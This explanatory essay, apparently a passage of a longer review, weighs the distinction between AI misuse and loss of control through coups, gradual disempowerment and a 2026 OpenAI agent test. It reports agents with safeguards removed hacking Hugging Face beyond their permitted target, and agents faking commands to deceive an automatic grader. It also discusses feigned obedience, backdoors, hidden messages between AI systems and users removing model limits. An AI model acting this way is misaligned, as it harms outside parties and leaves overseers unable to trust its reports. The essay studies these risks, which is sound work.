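Commenters also disagreed about how the two risks affect each other. The post says that preventing coups is worthwhile even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. One commenter replied that a human takeover might then be good news, since it could end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Suppose an AI takeover has a 20 percent chance and would destroy all the value of the future, while a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. The expected loss is 20 percent without a human takeover and 10 percent with one that prevents an AI takeover.

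The reply was that the two chances are connected. AI systems that seize a country and hand it to the person who asked are probably obedient, so they were unlikely to take over for themselves anyway. If their chance of doing so was really 2 percent, the human takeover raises the expected loss from 2 to 10 percent. This reply seems right for a coup that succeeds, but it doesn't apply if the AI is only pretending to obey.

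### Decisions that pass to AI systems step by step

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. For over a century, about 60 percent of US output has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would lose most of this income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would likewise have little incentive to represent its citizens.

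Competition drives the process. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, so even managers who would prefer to keep control hand it over. In the milder version, people remain rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

Every AI system in this story may follow its instructions, and someone authorises each step. Researchers disagree about what to call the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts it as loss of control by humanity, meaning the loss of our collective ability to set and reset goals. Uuk and colleagues' review of active loss of control leaves it out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a useful test for permanent loss of control: people must have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic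 way of regaining it. A hospital that lets software schedule its operations is far from meeting this test, because its managers can change the software's rules.

Irreversibility is the weakest part of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI and a steady loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may not manage to coordinate, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. That explains why resistance could be slow, but it is weaker evidence that resistance would fail while people still vote and own the companies. The early stages may also be easy to mistake for an ordinary change in the job market. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they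 compete with autonomous agents.

### How to classify the attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is a real example of the tester's case. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, and described their actions as unintended in its technical report. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes two experts who disagree about whether to call this "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, says that the agent had "not gone rogue" because it did what it was asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that "rogue" is fair if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. The agents' reasoning supports Hobbhahn, because some of them wrote that they had permission to attack only the test server.

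OpenAI didn't stop the agents in time, so the incident is best described as a limited loss of control, made possible by a deliberate decision to remove safeguards. Those safeguards were mainly meant to prevent misuse, yet OpenAI says the protections in its products would have identified the attack as unsafe. A measure designed for one risk can therefore also help prevent the other.

Hugging Face, the victim, had no way of knowing any of this when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and it correctly identified an autonomous AI system as the source. But it described an attacker bound by no usage policy, and suggested that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any. In fact, OpenAI had built the models and switched off the safeguards itself.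 OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

Stolen credentials and copied code look much the same whether a criminal or a runaway agent took them. The absence of a ransom demand didn't rule out a human attacker, because a spy wouldn't send one either. The evidence about intention was inside OpenAI, in the instructions it had given the agents and the reasoning they had written down.

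Even those records can be misleading. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, but the same trick could deceive a human investigator.

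Misuse filters have the same difficulty judging intention. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, their filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

The mistaken diagnosis made little difference to Hugging Face's immediate response, because it had to repair the weakness, replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected servers whoever was behind the attack. The mistake mattered more for ending the danger. The police can look for a criminal, but OpenAI needed the warning because other agents were still breaking into its own network.

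### Proposals to drop or replace the distinction

Krueger mainly objects that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out the most likely kind of disaster. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Calling the result misuse suggests that someone intended the harm, while calling it an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, which excuses people who should have known better.

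The July attack shows why he objects to the word. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran with the model's guardrails switched off. Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared to be neither well contained nor well monitored. But Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called this kind of testing "totally normal". If Saxe is right, both OpenAI and the wider industry were careless, which is close to what Krueger means by structural risk.

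Several commenters replied to Krueger that people often blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. One added that "structural" could excuse people too, because it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Calling such harm "unintended" avoids this dispute, since the word doesn't imply anything about blame. Krueger's point about incentives is more important, because fixing one model's goals doesn't reduce the competition that led its developer to hurry.

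Richard Ngo would drop the distinction altogether. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, argues that people will increasingly misuse AI by telling an agent to go off and do something harmful by itself. After that first instruction, the agent may act just as it would if it had chosen the goal. He also finds that researchers working on the two risks face similar technical problems:

| Loss of control | Misuse |
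|---|---|
| Monitoring what AI systems do | Monitoring what users do |
| Finding a model that behaves well until it sees a chance to defect | Finding a model with a backdoor, which makes it misbehave when it receives a secret signal |
| Stopping AI systems from passing each other hidden messages | Stopping people from using specially written prompts to get round a model's limits |

Ngo proposes talking instead about misaligned coalitions, which are groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. He says it usually doesn't matter whether the people or the AIs are in charge, and that the size of the coalition matters more. For example, publishing a model's weights is risky if the main danger is terrorists with biological weapons. If the main danger is governments, publishing might be better, because they will have the AI anyway and other people could use it for defence.

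This works well for coups, where it can be unclear who is really in charge. It fits the other cases poorly, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone trying to seize power. Who is in charge also affects what to do next, since arresting the human members of a coalition won't stop an AI that has its own reasons to continue, and retraining the AI won't stop people who can get another.

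*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a different reason to pay less attention to how people lose control. It argues that the concern should be the end state, because a single powerful agent and a slow drift can both leave people with formal authority that has no effect. That is a good reason to measure whether people can still overrule AI systems, but preventing the end state still requires knowing which route to it is likely.

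The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt distinguishes misuse from loss of control but expects misuse to make loss of control more likely, because tasks such as cyberattacks push models towards more aggressive goals than ordinary assistance does. For example, a state that built an AI to attack one company might end up with a system with a general drive to copy itself and infect new targets. People who misuse AI are also likely to be less careful. He therefore expects some of the largest risks to come from misuse and misalignment together. If one risk does increase the other, that is a reason to study them together, but not to treat them as the same thing.

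### Whether alignment makes misuse easier

Some measures may reduce one risk and increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that this is true of alignment, the work of making AI systems try to do what their designers or users want. Their argument concerns a future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work, and it has four premises:

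- Such a system could overpower humanity if it tried.
- If its goals differ from the ones its designers intended, it may well try, because power helps with most goals.
- If it does what its operators want, operators with bad goals could use it to overpower everyone else.
- Operators can't carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't do what they want.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making AI more obedient tends to reduce the risk of losing control and increase the risk of misuse, though this depends on circumstances. They accept that a misaligned system with limited goals, or one that acts mostly from habit, might pose a lower risk of takeover. An AI that served everyone's interests, and not only its operators', would in principle remove the conflict. A partly aligned AI could pose both risks, because it might be obedient enough to help with one catastrophic crime but too unreliable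 to stay under control.

The kind of risk depends largely on whether the AI keeps up with changes in what its operators want. If it shares only the goals they had when they trained it, they will find it hard to use for a new crime, but it may later come into conflict with them. If it always follows their current wishes, they keep control and can use it for any purpose.

The obvious objection is that companies already train models to refuse some requests. A made-up example shows how much this matters:

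| Model | Harmful tasks it can complete | Harmful requests it refuses | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Trained only to do what users want | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Trained to keep the developer's limits as well | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |
| The same model after a user removes the limits | 90% | 0% | 90% |

The trade-off is clear for a model that only obeys its users, but alignment training that includes the developer's limits makes misuse rarer than it was at the start. A model that refuses a malicious user is doing what the developer wants, so better alignment with the developer can reduce both misuse by users and loss of control.

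This lasts only while the limits stay in place. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that users keep finding prompts that get around the limits, and that a tiny amount of further training can remove them. The argument is therefore strongest for models that users can retrain, especially those with public weights.

The limits a developer sets on its model also do not restrain the developer itself, or a government that takes over the developer. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct their goals. But whoever can correct a system's goals can also give it a harmful one. The alternative is a model with values of its own that would refuse to help even its developer stage a coup. Some commenters on *AI-enabled coups* favour this, while another warns that if the values turned out to be terrible, nobody could change them. Refusals can weaken the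 trade-off between users and everyone else, but the trade-off between the developer and everyone else remains severe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend favouring measures that should reduce both risks, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside assessments before release, and making companies liable for harm. They also see promise in robustness, which includes making a model's good behaviour harder to undo. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge because it gives criminals and careless users access to powerful models, but also helps independent safety researchers and makes it less likely that a few people will control the technology.

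### Where the distinction helps and where it misleads

The trade-off is a good reason to keep the distinction, because we could not describe the trade-off if we treated the two risks as one. The two risks also have different causes, so checking customers more carefully does not reduce the risk from agents running on a company's own servers.

Estimating the two risks also requires different evidence. For misuse, testers need to know what a model can do when someone asks it to cause harm, and how many people would ask. For loss of control, they need to know what the model does when nobody has asked for harm. A high score on OpenAI's July hacking test would not have shown whether the models would attack an outsider, and the company learned that they would only when they attacked one.

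The distinction also helps people understand what the warnings are about. One of Krueger's critics says newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI killing everyone must be about people who want that to happen, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise.

The distinction works less well as a label for individual incidents. An investigator who has to choose between "misuse" and "loss of control" for the extortionist's agent will lose information, so it would be better to record the answers to the four questions separately. The label is also of little use in assigning blame, since a company can be grossly negligent without intending any harm. It is a poor way to divide a safety budget, because some safeguards, such as monitoring, help against both risks.

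The distinction is least useful for gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a malicious person or a disobedient AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. They also propose measuring how much influence people have lost and finding ways to protect what remains, but say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.
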